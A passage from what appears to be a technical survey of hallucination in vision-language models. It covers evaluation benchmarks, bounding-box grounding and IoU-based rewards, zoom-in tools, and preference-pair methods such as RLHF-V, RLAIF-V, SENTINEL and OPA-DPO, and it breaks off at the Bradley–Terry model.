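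If Ben-Levi and colleagues are right, removing text shortcuts from training data would fix only the first failure. The evidence is thin so far, and they describe the split as a hypothesis. Many of the radiology questions are yes-or-no, so a model that did use the image could easily give the same answer as it gave without one, and that answer would be labelled a mirage. Altering the internal vectors and seeing whether the answers change would test the hypothesis.

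### Which measure for which question

| What the team wants to know | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model invent objects in descriptions? | Per-object CHAIR, or AMBER | Coverage and length |
| Does it get attributes and relations right? | HalFscore, or AMBER's questions | Precision and recall separately |
| Does it agree that absent objects are there? | POPE | Yes ratio |
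| Does it notice a missing or wrong image? | Phantom-0, plus blank and wrong images | Refusals on valid images, and the exact prompt |
| Does a benchmark need its images? | Mirage score | The score corrected for chance |
| Does an answer depend on a particular object? | Masking that object, as in POPEv2 | Accuracy with the object visible |

MMHal-Bench is useful as a rough check on open questions, but it is too small to settle close comparisons.

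Some of POPE's reference answers are wrong because they come from MSCOCO's annotations, in which Rohrbach and colleagues had already noticed gaps in 2018. For instance, annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave things out. If a clock is in the picture but not in the annotations, a model that correctly says yes is marked wrong. Neuhaus and Hein relabelled the images for *RePOPE* (2025) and found that the errors were unevenly spread and that correcting them changed the ranking of models. When two models differ by only a point or two on POPE, evaluators should check the pictures on which they disagree before calling either one better.

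## Teaching a model to point to its evidence

A box around the part of the image that a claim refers to lets a reader check the claim. Localisation training makes models better at drawing these boxes. Many researchers have hoped it would also make models invent fewer objects, since they have to point at each one, but the most direct test so far found almost no effect on the accuracy of their claims.

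### Writing a box as text

A box takes four numbers, the horizontal and vertical positions of two opposite corners. The simplest way for a language model to produce them is to write them as text. Training then works as follows:

1. Developers take an image in which someone has linked a phrase to a region, such as "the clock above the sink" to a box around that clock.
2. They divide the coordinates by the image's width and height and round them. The box becomes something like [0.62, 0.08, 0.70, 0.19], whatever the size of the image.
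3. They turn the pair into a question and an answer. The question can give the phrase and ask for the box, or give the box and ask for a description. In a third version, grounded captioning, the answer describes the whole image and gives a box for each object.
4. They train the model to predict the answer word by word, digits included, as in any other instruction tuning.

Rounding coordinates limits how precisely a model can point. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, coordinates from 0 to 1 with two decimal places move in steps of 40 pixels, which is enough to miss a distant road sign. A scale from 0 to 1,000, which some newer systems use, cuts the steps to 4 pixels.

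Other systems divide the image into a fixed grid and give each position its own special token, which adds parameters to train. Both methods were in use by June 2023, when Shikra wrote coordinates as plain text and Kosmos-2 used special tokens. Ferret followed in October and let users ask about regions of any shape.

Much of the phrase-to-region data comes from human annotators. The data mix in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) is typical. It includes 320,000 examples from the RefCOCO collections, which pair descriptions with objects in MSCOCO photographs, another 320,000 from Visual Genome, and 150,000 captions with boxes from Flickr30k Entities. Some recent projects generate the data automatically with SAM3, a model that outlines the objects matching a short phrase.

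### Scoring the overlap

The standard score for a box is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

If two boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share an area of 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, so their IoU is 5,000 / 15,000, or one third. Most tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one is a miss even though it contains half of the object. A box shifted sideways by at most 33 pixels would pass.

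IoU heavily penalizes small position errors on small objects. A 5-pixel shift leaves a 100-pixel box with an IoU of 0.90 but a 10-pixel box with only 0.33. IoU also heavily penalizes boxes that are much larger than the object. A 200-by-200-pixel box centred on a 100-by-100 object contains all of it but scores 0.25, though a person checking the answer might find the box useful.

The choice of threshold can change which model ranks first. On *GAVEL* (2026), a benchmark for locating errors in captions, GPT-5 did best at a threshold of 0.3, but Qwen3-VL-30B did best at 0.5 and 0.7.

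### Rewarding the box itself

Word-by-word training works poorly for coordinates because the loss doesn't depend on which wrong digit the model gives more probability to. If the reference digit is 2, a 3 would barely move the box, but a 9 would move it a long way. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the finished box. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely.

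Developers differ on how to turn IoU into a reward. *DVGBench* (2026), which works with drone photographs, gives 1 if the IoU exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If none of a model's attempts exceeds 0.5, they all score 0, and training cannot favour the better ones. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) addresses this problem in medical images by adjusting the requirement to the model's performance during training. Using the IoU itself as the reward gives partial credit, but a box just beside the object still scores 0, as does one in the far corner of the image. *MedMO* (2026) therefore uses a generalised IoU, which also distinguishes between boxes that do not overlap the target.

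More elaborate rewards can make training unstable. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) reports this problem with its first reward, which had six components and 15 adjustable settings. Its final reward was the IoU of the last box plus a small bonus for boxes in a readable format.

A reward for good boxes also does little if the model never learned to write any. In *SpatialCORE* (2026), a model that had no supervised training on examples with boxes eventually stopped producing boxes.

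### One method in detail

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, trained Gemma 3 4B to write boxes into its reasoning, so that a phrase like "blue mug" comes with the mug's coordinates. They collected reasoning from larger models on questions about counting and spatial relations, and kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers. A language model listed the objects that each piece of reasoning relied on, and a software agent searched for them with SAM3. The agent could choose among SAM3's outlines but could not write coordinates itself, which kept it from making them up. This produced 19,909 examples with 107,613 marked mentions of objects.

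After supervised training on these examples came reinforcement learning. For each object on the reference list, a small model finds the matching box in the new reasoning, if there is one, and a program computes the IoU. The box score is the average over all listed objects. If the list has a mug and a chair, and the model boxes the mug with an IoU of 0.8 and never boxes the chair, the score is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. Extra boxes cost nothing up to a cap, because the list may be incomplete. The full reward is

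reward = N(answer + 0.1 × reasoning format + 0.1 × box format − cut-off penalty) + 0.5 × N(box score),

where "answer" scores the final answer for correctness, the penalty is 1 if the response ran out of space, and N puts the two parts on a common scale.

The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column shows a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family that had none of this training.

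| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Boxes, no box reward | Boxes, with box reward | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.3 | 37.2 | 38.8 | – |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.9 | 10.7 | 11.2 | – |
| VSR (spatial) | 56.7 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 69.3 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 49.1 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 25.4 | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 22.7 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 30.9 |

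The box reward raised scores on all six benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.8 points, but most of the improvement over the original model had other causes. Some of the training questions came from the training portions of VSR, SpatialMQA and MultihopSpatial, so training on similar questions may explain much of the gain, including the lead over the 27-billion-parameter model on MultihopSpatial. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that reasoned in words alone, and it did far worse than even the original model. However, its responses got steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the boxes.

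Single points worked better than boxes for counting, where the model only has to tell the objects apart, and about as well as boxes for spatial questions. Rewarding accurate points did not consistently improve results. Moving a point within an object does not change its score, so the reward gives the model little guidance on how to improve.

This reward doesn't measure whether the text around a box is accurate. The model could box the mug perfectly, wrongly call it cracked, and lose no reward as long as the final answer was right.

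### Letting the model zoom in

OpenAI's o3 popularised a more active approach, in which the model writes the coordinates of a region to inspect while it is reasoning. A program cuts that region out of the original image, enlarges it and feeds it back through the encoder, and the model continues with the new image vectors in its input. DeepEyes and PixelReasoner are well-known open models that learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

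The accuracy gains are real, but little of the improvement seems to come from the zooming. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to use a cropping tool and tested them with and without it throughout training. More than 70% of the total change in performance also appeared when the models were tested without the tool. When the researchers repeated the training with no tool, Qwen2.5-VL reached 64.4% accuracy without cropping, against 63.6% after training with the tool.

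Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested whether such models use the content of their crops. After each model requested its first crop, they replaced it with either a crop containing the object in question or a random crop without it, then examined the text the model generated next.

| Model | Denied an object that was in the crop (%) | Reported an object that was not (%) |
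|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 |
| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 |
| FaithTwI (their own) | 8.7 | 2.2 |

DeepEyes reported the object almost regardless of what the crop contained. It also did this with 94% of its own crops that missed the object, so the swap was not the only cause. CodeV erred in the opposite direction, although its training had explicitly rewarded it for zooming into the right place.

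When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training of DeepEyes, its false reports rose from 52% to 100% while its accuracy without the tool rose from 72% to 83%. They suspect that the training questions are to blame. If a model can already answer a question from the whole image, it earns the reward whatever it makes of the crop. So they trained FaithTwI on questions where the correct crop still helps, choosing a question only if

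accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy with the whole image alone ≥ δ,

where δ is a minimum gain and both accuracies come from the model as it is at that point in training. The finished model scored 77.3% with zooming and 71.5% without on HR-Bench 8K, a set of questions about very large images. DeepEyes gained only 1.4 points from zooming there.

### Does pointing reduce hallucination?

Shikra and Ferret, among other papers, suggested that localisation training reduces hallucination. As Geigle and colleagues point out, the evidence came mainly from yes-or-no questions, often about MSCOCO photographs that the models had trained on. For a cleaner test, they trained versions of the same model that differed only in whether the training included locating described objects, grounded captioning, both or neither. They repeated this with three language models, and with a second type of connector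 for one of them. They tested the models on MSCOCO and on Objects365, which covers 365 types of object and was not in the training data.

The versions trained on both localisation tasks did learn to point. With the standard connector, they placed 72% to 74% of boxes correctly on RefCOCO. The table shows the share of mentioned objects that the model invented (per-object CHAIR) on Objects365, without localisation training and with both tasks.

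| Language model | Short captions, without → with (%) | Long captions, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.5 → 12.5 | 30.8 → 26.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.0 → 12.3 | 27.2 → 27.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4 → 12.6 | 26.1 → 26.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, other connector | 15.8 → 16.7 | 31.5 → 35.1 |

Only Llama-3 improved clearly. The last model got worse, but it had barely learned to localise, with 42% of boxes correct, so it is a weaker test of the idea.

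The yes-or-no questions also gave mixed results. After Llama-3 learned to locate described objects, its accuracy on Objects365 object types not on the MSCOCO list rose from 58% to 65% when the absent objects often appear in such scenes, but fell from 79% to 71% when they were chosen at random. A model that had simply become more likely to answer "no" would show the same pattern.

Geigle and colleagues also had the trained models write bounding boxes while captioning. On Objects365, this lowered the share of invented objects by up to 2.4 points, but coverage, already below 30%, fell by 2 to 4 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from captions mentioning fewer objects.

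Their models were small, used a low-resolution encoder, and were trained only briefly. They acknowledge that an effect might appear at larger scale. A later survey, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), still describes the question as needing further investigation.

The limited newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *GroundSight* (2025), cropping to the region that a separate object detector chose lowered accuracy by nearly 5% and left the hallucination rate about the same. Another cropping method raised both accuracy and the hallucination rate.

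Zhao and colleagues hid the relevant object in about 7.5% of FaithTwI's training questions, so that the right response was to say the question could not be answered. A version trained without these questions still recognised what was in its crops 91.5% of the time, against 94.5% for the full model. But it scored only 31.7% on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark, against the full model's 70.7%, and 79.7% against 93.6% on RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE. Reading the crop correctly was evidently not enough to do well on these benchmarks, and practice in declining to answer accounted for most of the gap in scores.

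### Right box, wrong claim

The captions that Geigle and colleagues collected show that a model can draw a box for a claim and still get the claim wrong. One model drew an accurate box around a rhino but called it an elephant. Another box correctly held an apple, but the caption described the apple as peeled when it was not. In a third picture, the model invented a woman and drew a box for her. Having to draw a box did not prevent this error, because a model can make up plausible box coordinates as easily as it can make up an object.

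A model that marks the right region with a box can still draw the rest of its answer from its language prior. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) show cases in which a model's attention, the weight it gives to different parts of its input, is on the right region but the answer is wrong.

Models also often answer correctly but draw boxes that do not support the answer. In *Benchmarking Answer-Grounding Consistency in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about aerial images and checked whether the boxes supported the answers. If a model says there are ten storage tanks and boxes nine of them, it would get a high score on a standard localisation measure, but the boxes do not support "ten". GeoChat did worst, with boxes that failed to support 51% of its correct answers. Answer accuracy is a poor guide to whether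 the boxes support the answers. InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both answered about 77% of all questions correctly, yet the boxes supported 59% of InternVL3-8B's correct answers and 94% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

Some of these models write the answer and the boxes in separate steps, so it is unsurprising that the two sometimes disagree. But InternVL3-8B wrote both in one response and still did badly. Greater general ability may not fix the problem either, since *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and stronger models were no less affected.

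In *SciEGQA* (2025), one model draws a box on a page of a scientific paper, and a second, fixed model answers from the cropped region. Across 14 box-drawing models, average IoU and answer accuracy had a 0.98 correlation. A bad box leads to a bad answer in this setup because the second model depends on the crop for its evidence, whereas a model that writes boxes alongside its answer doesn't have to rely on them.

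Finding the right object can also be the hard part of answering a question. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on crowded scenes with an average of 48 other objects of the same kind as the target. Marking the target directly in the image raised accuracy by about 15.5 points.

### When boxes are worth their cost

Boxes are most useful when a person has to check the answer. If the model marks the right line on a scanned invoice, an accountant who asked for the total can confirm it without searching the page. None of these studies measured whether people catch more errors with boxes than without, so the case for them rests mainly on common sense.

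This approach also depends on accurate boxes. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), which tests models on extracting information from documents, no model's average IoU exceeded 14.4%, and models often extracted the correct text but gave the wrong location. A team that plans to show boxes to users should first measure, on its own documents, how often a correct answer comes with a box that supports it.

Boxes that agree with the answer can still mislead. Qwen3-VL-8B's boxes matched its stated number on 72% of counting questions, but the number was also right on only 51%. On about 22% of questions, then, a user who counted the boxes would have confirmed a wrong answer. Boxes also can't show what the model left out, and an answer like "there are no ships" gives it nothing to point to.

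The case for training a model to draw boxes around its evidence is weaker if nobody will look at them. Boxes take effort to annotate and lengthen every answer, and the evidence that they reduce hallucination is poor. Zooming in on parts of the image also takes time. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 1.7 to 3.6 times higher throughput for a model that reasons with generated "visual tokens" instead of real crops.

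### What a second look cannot recover

Zooming can recover a missed detail if the detail was lost when the image was shrunk for the encoder, because a crop from the original file contains pixels the encoder has never processed. This can help a great deal with small text. When Zou and colleagues cropped images to the regions the model had attended to, Qwen-VL's accuracy on scanned documents rose from 77.3% to 82.5%. Its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 62.4% to 60.6%, perhaps because cropping removes the surroundings.

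Enlarging an image cannot recover detail that is missing from the original file. Methods that only re-read the first set of image vectors, or that generate visual tokens from them as Chen and colleagues do, cannot recover detail those vectors lack. A sharper view also will not help if the encoder confuses two similar shapes at any size.

The model also has to decide where to zoom based on its first, coarse view. If the encoder missed an object completely, the model may have no reason to look there. Ma and colleagues found 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the cropping tool, both before and after training, and that the trained model still got wrong with it. In 271 of them, the model never asked for a crop. The researchers examined a sample of 100 of these and judged that it should have cropped in 82. Scaled up, that means the model should have cropped but didn't in about 60%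 of the 370 failures. In the remaining 99 questions, the model did crop, but it chose the wrong region 52 times, misread a crop that contained the answer 37 times, and found the right region but couldn't make out the detail 10 times.

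## Collecting the preference pairs

Training a model to draw bounding boxes does little to stop it from describing objects that aren't in the image. Preference pairs target false claims more directly by contrasting a chosen answer with a rejected one. Most of the methods below train on their pairs with DPO or a close variant, so they differ mainly in where the answers come from and who or what picks the better one.

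Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, use a photograph of a kitchen with a dining table in the middle, which the model has to describe in detail. Here are two of its sentences, slightly shortened:

- Chosen: "The table is surrounded by chairs, with a vase of flowers on it."
- Rejected: "The table is set with forks and knives."

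The photograph shows the vase but no forks or knives, and the model should learn from that difference. But the chosen sentence is also five words longer, and it mentions chairs. *RLHF-V* divides the difference between two answers into what people really prefer, shallow patterns that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Random variation only means that training needs more pairs. Shallow patterns, such as chosen answers usually being longer, do more harm because they can lead to reward hacking.

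### People correct the answer

For RLHF-V (2023), annotators made each chosen answer by correcting only the wrong segments of the rejected one. For example, "The table is set with forks and knives" might become "The table is set with a vase of flowers". The rest of the answer stays the same, so length and style are weak clues to which answer is preferred.

The dataset had only 1,400 answers, but they averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%, so the pairs covered errors that a check for objects alone would miss. People then graded the trained model's answers to 146 questions. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but only about half of that drop came from the pairs. Extra fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of short questions and answers written by people, had already lowered the rate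 to 65.1%.

The drawback is the labour of finding every error and working out what the image really shows. HA-DPO, another 2023 method, gave this job to GPT-4. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) describes how GPT-4 compared descriptions of photographs with existing human annotations, found the unsupported claims and rewrote them. This produced about 6,000 training examples. GPT-4 could only be as thorough as the annotations, and it wrote the corrections in its own words.

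### Errors added on purpose

Adding an error to an answer is easier than finding one, because the location of an added error is already known. POVID, from 2024, had GPT-4V add plausible mistakes to good answers, so that our chosen sentence might gain "and a bowl of fruit". It also distorted images to bring out mistakes that the model itself tends to make. POVID had 17,000 examples.

But an added error may be one that the model would never make. If a model tends to mention nonexistent cutlery when it describes dining tables, teaching it that the fruit bowl is wrong does not correct that tendency. The distorted images partly avoid this problem, though a model may make different mistakes on a noisy picture than on a clear one.

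Reported results for POVID and HA-DPO differ between papers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, re-tested the released models on AMBER. LLaVA-1.5-7B invented at least one object in 34.7% of its descriptions before preference training, 34.3% after POVID and 35.6% after HA-DPO. Nam and Jeong report 28.7% for POVID and 30.9% for HA-DPO, as do Peng and colleagues, and both groups report slightly higher rates before training. Even these lower rates are well above those of later methods.

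### Another model rates the answers

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) replaced human annotators with a model judge in *VLFeedback*. They collected 82,400 questions and instructions, had at least four models from a pool of twelve respond to each, and asked GPT-4V to rate every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They then paired the responses to each prompt, marked the one with the higher average rating as preferred, and discarded ties, which left 399,400 pairs. At the reported price of $0.004 per question, the ratings cost about $330. At the $0.50 per sample that the paper reports for an earlier human-labelled dataset, a set this size would have cost about $41,000.

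The researchers trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs and called the result Silkie, a name they had already used for *Silkie* (2023), the first version of the work. Its score on the perception part of MME, a general benchmark, rose from 1,439 to 1,540. They also tried two shortcuts that needed no ratings. Always preferring the longest answer lowered the score to 1,334, and always preferring GPT-4V's answer lowered it to 1,210, even though ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4V's answers raised it to 1,583. GPT-4V's answers were therefore good training material but did harm when they were always preferred, probably because the model could tell GPT-4V's style from that of weaker models without learning much about the image.

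RLAIF-V, also from 2024, removed most of this difference in style. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had the model being trained answer each question several times with different random seeds, so that both sides of a pair came from the same writer. The rest went as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, such as "there are forks on the table".
2. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
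3. An open vision-language model answers the question from the image. A claim counts as wrong if "no" is more probable than "yes".
4. The answer with fewer wrong claims wins. The researchers keep at most two pairs per question and drop pairs with very short winners, until winners and losers differ in average length by less than a word.

With the answers split, people agreed that the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one in 96.7% of the pairs, compared with 66.7% when the same open model scored whole answers. Over four rounds of 4,000 instructions each, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench, a CHAIR-style test on 300 MSCOCO photographs. The share of answers in which people found an error of any type fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%.

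RLAIF-V needed no paid model, but collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, while training took six. The method also can't correct an error that appears in every answer the model samples. If every answer mentions forks that aren't in the image, both answers in the preference pair contain the error, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid it.

### Object detectors pick the winner

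Some teams replace the judge with an object detector. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* introduces CHAIR-DPO, which samples two answers from the model, runs the detector on the image, computes each answer's per-object CHAIR score and chooses the answer with the lower score. For a kitchen image, the chosen answer mentions a table, chairs and a vase, all present, and scores 0/3. The rejected answer mentions a table, forks and knives, and scores 2/3 because the forks and knives are absent.

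The researchers discarded every pair with equal scores, nearly 90% of the data, and still had 70,000 pairs left. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these cut the share of AMBER descriptions with an invented object from 35.0% to 14.7%, though the model also mentioned fewer real objects. The method is simple and needs few resources, but it ignores any object CHAIR doesn't check, so a sentence about pendant lights above the table wouldn't affect an answer's score.

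SENTINEL, the source of the kitchen example, checks each sentence before the model writes the next. The model samples several possible next sentences, a parser lists the objects in each, and two detectors that accept any object name search the image for them. If both detectors fail to find an object, the sentence counts as hallucinated. If both find every object, it counts as factual. When they disagree about an object, as they did about spoons in the kitchen, SENTINEL ignores that object. It then pairs a factual sentence, as the chosen answer, with a hallucinated one, as the rejected answer. Finally, it adds the factual sentence to the description and repeats the process for the next sentence.

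Peng and colleagues chose this design because invented objects become more common towards the end of a description, and removing one early made later ones rarer. The text before each pair also affects how much training reduces hallucination. After training on 8,600 pairs that followed error-free text, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 4.3% of its Object HalBench descriptions, down from 52.7%. The rate was 8.6% when pairs followed the model's ordinary text and 14.3% when they followed hallucinated text.

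### Why the model's own mistakes matter

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which most of these teams used. The last column gives the share of AMBER descriptions with at least one invented object. Its figures for HA-DPO and POVID come from the re-test by Yang and colleagues.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Training examples | Before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | GPT-4's correction | Model-written description | 6,000 | 34.7 → 35.6 |
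| POVID | Existing good answer | Added errors, or errors from a distorted image | 17,000 | 34.7 → 34.3 |
| RLAIF-V | Model's own | Model's own | 16,000 | 34.7 → 16.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | Model's own | Model's own | 70,000 | 35.0 → 14.7 |
| SENTINEL | Model's own sentence | Model's own sentence | 8,600 | 35.5 → 14.6 |
| OPA-DPO | Existing good answer or GPT-4V's correction, after fine-tuning on both | Model's own | 4,800 | 34.7 → 11.6 |
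| ViPSy | Model's own, written with hints | Model's own, written with hints | 7,000 | 36.8 → 9.6 |

The methods also differ in their judges, training settings and effect on coverage, so the table is not a controlled comparison. Still, the amount of data explains very little of the difference in results. The methods that did best used on-policy data, which are answers generated by the model being trained, except for OPA-DPO, which first made outside answers familiar to the model.

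The rejected answer should be one the model might plausibly write. As the fruit bowl example shows, if the model would almost never have written a phrase, making it rarer changes nothing that a user would notice.

The problem with the chosen answer is that DPO depends on how much its probability has grown since training began, not on how large it is. Suppose the model initially gives a correction written by GPT-4V a probability of one in a trillion, and training raises this a million times while the probability of the rejected answer stays the same. At a common setting (β = 0.1), the pair's weight in further training falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the model would still write the correction only once in a million attempts.

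Yang and colleagues go further and argue that DPO can never teach an answer whose starting probability is close to zero, because the penalty for moving away from the reference model would become infinite. That claim is too strong for real models, which give every possible word at least a small probability. But in practice, they found that ordinary DPO hardly changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers.

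### Making corrections familiar first

In OPA-DPO, the model answers a question, and GPT-4V changes the wrong sentences as little as possible. Before any preference training, OPA-DPO fine-tunes the model on these corrections and on existing good answers, so that it becomes reasonably likely to write them. DPO then uses the fine-tuned model as the reference model and the uncorrected answers as the rejected ones.

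The rate of AMBER descriptions with an invented object was 11.6% with the fine-tuning step and 22.6% without it, at almost the same coverage. Only part of this 11-point difference is evidence for on-policy data, because fine-tuning on good answers had already reduced the rate from 34.7% to 23.2% before DPO began. If fine-tuning and DPO had each removed their usual proportion of errors, the combined rate would have been about 15.1%. The actual rate was 3.5 points lower, which is a fairer estimate of what DPO gained from on-policy data. By the same calculation, the gain is larger for the 13-billion-parameter model, which reached 12.8% compared with an expected 18.5%.

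Corrections also have to stay within what the model can see. When the RLHF-V researchers fine-tuned their finished model on 1,200 of GPT-4V's image descriptions, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with a hallucination went back up from 55.5% to 75.3%. GPT-4V took in images at a much higher resolution, so a smaller model that imitates its level of detail has to guess at some of what it describes.

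### Giving the model hints

ViPSy, the method of Nam and Jeong, tries to get better answers out of the model without putting another model's words in its mouth. It builds each pair in five steps:

1. The model describes the photograph eight times.
2. An image generator draws a new picture from each description.
3. A judge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each drawing with the photograph and lists the objects they share.
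4. The judge merges the lists into one set of hints. An object that keeps turning up is probably in the photograph.
5. The model writes eight new descriptions with the hints in front of it, and the judge picks the best and the worst.

During training the model gets only the photograph and the original question, so it has to learn to answer without the hints. Nam and Jeong summarise the results as an average of five hallucination scores from AMBER and Object HalBench. Training lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average from 25.2 to 3.7. Without hints it reached 7.1, so most of the improvement came from sampling the model's own answers and comparing them. The hints seem to have put ViPSy ahead of SENTINEL, whose scores in the same comparison average 5.2.

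The gains are much smaller on newer models. On the same average, ViPSy reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 9.5 to 8.2 and InternVL3.5-8B's from 8.7 to 6.8. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and makes many errors that are easy to remove, so the large reductions in the table are a poor guide to what to expect from a current model.

### Familiar words or familiar errors?

Another model's answers differ from the trained model's own in both wording and mistakes. Three experiments help separate these two differences.

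- Yu and colleagues kept the RLAIF-V recipe but replaced the chosen answers with human-written corrections. The Object HalBench rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, although the corrections were more accurate.
- Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword both sentences in each SENTINEL pair. The rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%, and a score for general ability (MM-Vet) fell from 32.6 to 31.3.
- Nam and Jeong had other models write the descriptions in step 5 of ViPSy. The average hallucination score rose from 3.7 to 11.2 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 15.6 with GPT-5 mini and 16.0 with Qwen3-VL-30B.

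GPT-4's rewording did little harm. It presumably left the forks and knives in place and put both sentences in the same style. In the first experiment, only the preferred answers changed style, which gave the model a shortcut. In the third, both answers came from the same source, so style can hardly have revealed which one was preferred, but the errors were no longer LLaVA's. Strong models also make fewer errors, so the best and worst of their eight descriptions may have differed very little. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems tolerable as long as both answers share it. It is more important that the rejected answer contains a mistake the model really makes.

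Preference pairs go out of date. As training removes the common errors, a fixed dataset reflects the model's remaining errors less and less, so Yu and colleagues collected new answers in each of their four rounds. Pairs also don't always transfer well between models. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak results of the RLHF-V data on LLaVA-1.5 (28.5% on Object HalBench) to the answers having come from models with different errors. But pairs they had collected from one model, OmniLMM-12B, reduced hallucination in four others, so models evidently share many mistakes.

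### Whole answers, sentences or segments

Labeling a whole answer is quick, but the label doesn't show which part was wrong. If a rejected description has eight sentences and the only false one mentions forks that aren't in the image, DPO can make the seven true sentences less likely too. The annotator may also have no good choice, as when one answer mentions the nonexistent forks and the other gets the number of chairs wrong.

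ViGoR (2024) had people mark errors sentence by sentence and trained a reward model on the marks. SENTINEL compares single sentences that follow the same text. RLHF-V collects feedback on segments smaller than a sentence and multiplies the weight of the corrected words by five during training.

The evidence for finer feedback is mixed. RLHF-V did about as well with 200 corrected answers as with 2,200 whole-answer comparisons from an older dataset, LLaVA-RLHF. But the corrected answers came from the model being trained and the older comparisons did not, so part of the advantage may come from correcting the model's own errors. Giving the corrected words extra weight lowered the share of answers with a hallucination only slightly, from 57.5% to 55.5%, or three answers out of 146. Yang and colleagues weight whole sentences by how bad the error is. The effect was similarly small, with the AMBER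 rate falling from 12.6% to 11.6%. Locating the error probably matters more for building the pairs than for setting the weights.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Pairs also vary in difficulty. If the rejected answer describes an object that is obviously not in the image, almost any model would already prefer the other answer. DA-DPO uses existing vision-language models to estimate each pair's difficulty and gives easy pairs less weight, so that training focuses on differences the model hasn't already learned. Nam and Jeong describe TPR as building pairs by swapping parts of an answer for alternatives the model itself wrote, and introducing harder rejected answers as training goes on. In their comparison, TPR scored 20.4% on AMBER, better than POVID but worse than RLAIF-V and SENTINEL.

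The most useful pairs are easy for the judge and hard for the model. In the pair about the forks, a glance at the photograph shows which answer is right, but a model that associates dining tables with cutlery is likely to get it wrong. When the judge cannot tell which of two answers is better, the label is close to random. This is consistent with the results of CHAIR-DPO, which did better after dropping ties, the pairs that were hardest to call. Its AMBER rate was 17.2% with the ties and 14.7% without them.

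### Signs of a bad choice

The team can find many of these faults before training by checking a sample of a few hundred pairs, and the others by comparing the model's answers from before and after training.

| Choice | How it goes wrong | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the chosen answers | Another model or a person writes them, and the rejected ones come from the model | A program that reads only the two texts can pick the winner from style, and the chosen answers stay improbable after training |
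| Length | Winners are usually longer, or usually shorter | "Pick the longer one" gets far more or far fewer than half of the labels right, and the trained model's answers change length |
| Where the errors come from | Someone added errors that the model never makes | The model strongly prefers the chosen answer before training, and its own hallucination rate barely moves afterwards |
| Sampling | Every sampled answer repeats the same error | That error is as common after training as before |
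| What the checker covers | It checks only a fixed list of objects | Invented objects fall, but wrong colours, counts and positions do not |
| How the winner is scored | Only errors count, so saying less wins | Winners mention fewer real objects than losers |
| Size of the labelled unit | One label covers a long answer with several errors | Annotators disagree, and rejected answers contain many true claims that the chosen ones lack |
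| Close calls | Near-ties stay in the data | Many winners change when the judge labels the same pairs again |
| Age of the pairs | The team keeps using pairs from an earlier version of the model | The rejected answers contain errors that the current model no longer makes |

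## Deciding which answer wins

A preference pair records only which of two answers won. To train on it, developers have to turn that result into a number. They usually do this by assuming that every answer has a hidden score and that the answer with the higher score is more likely to win.

### From comparisons to scores

The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that answer A beats answer B:

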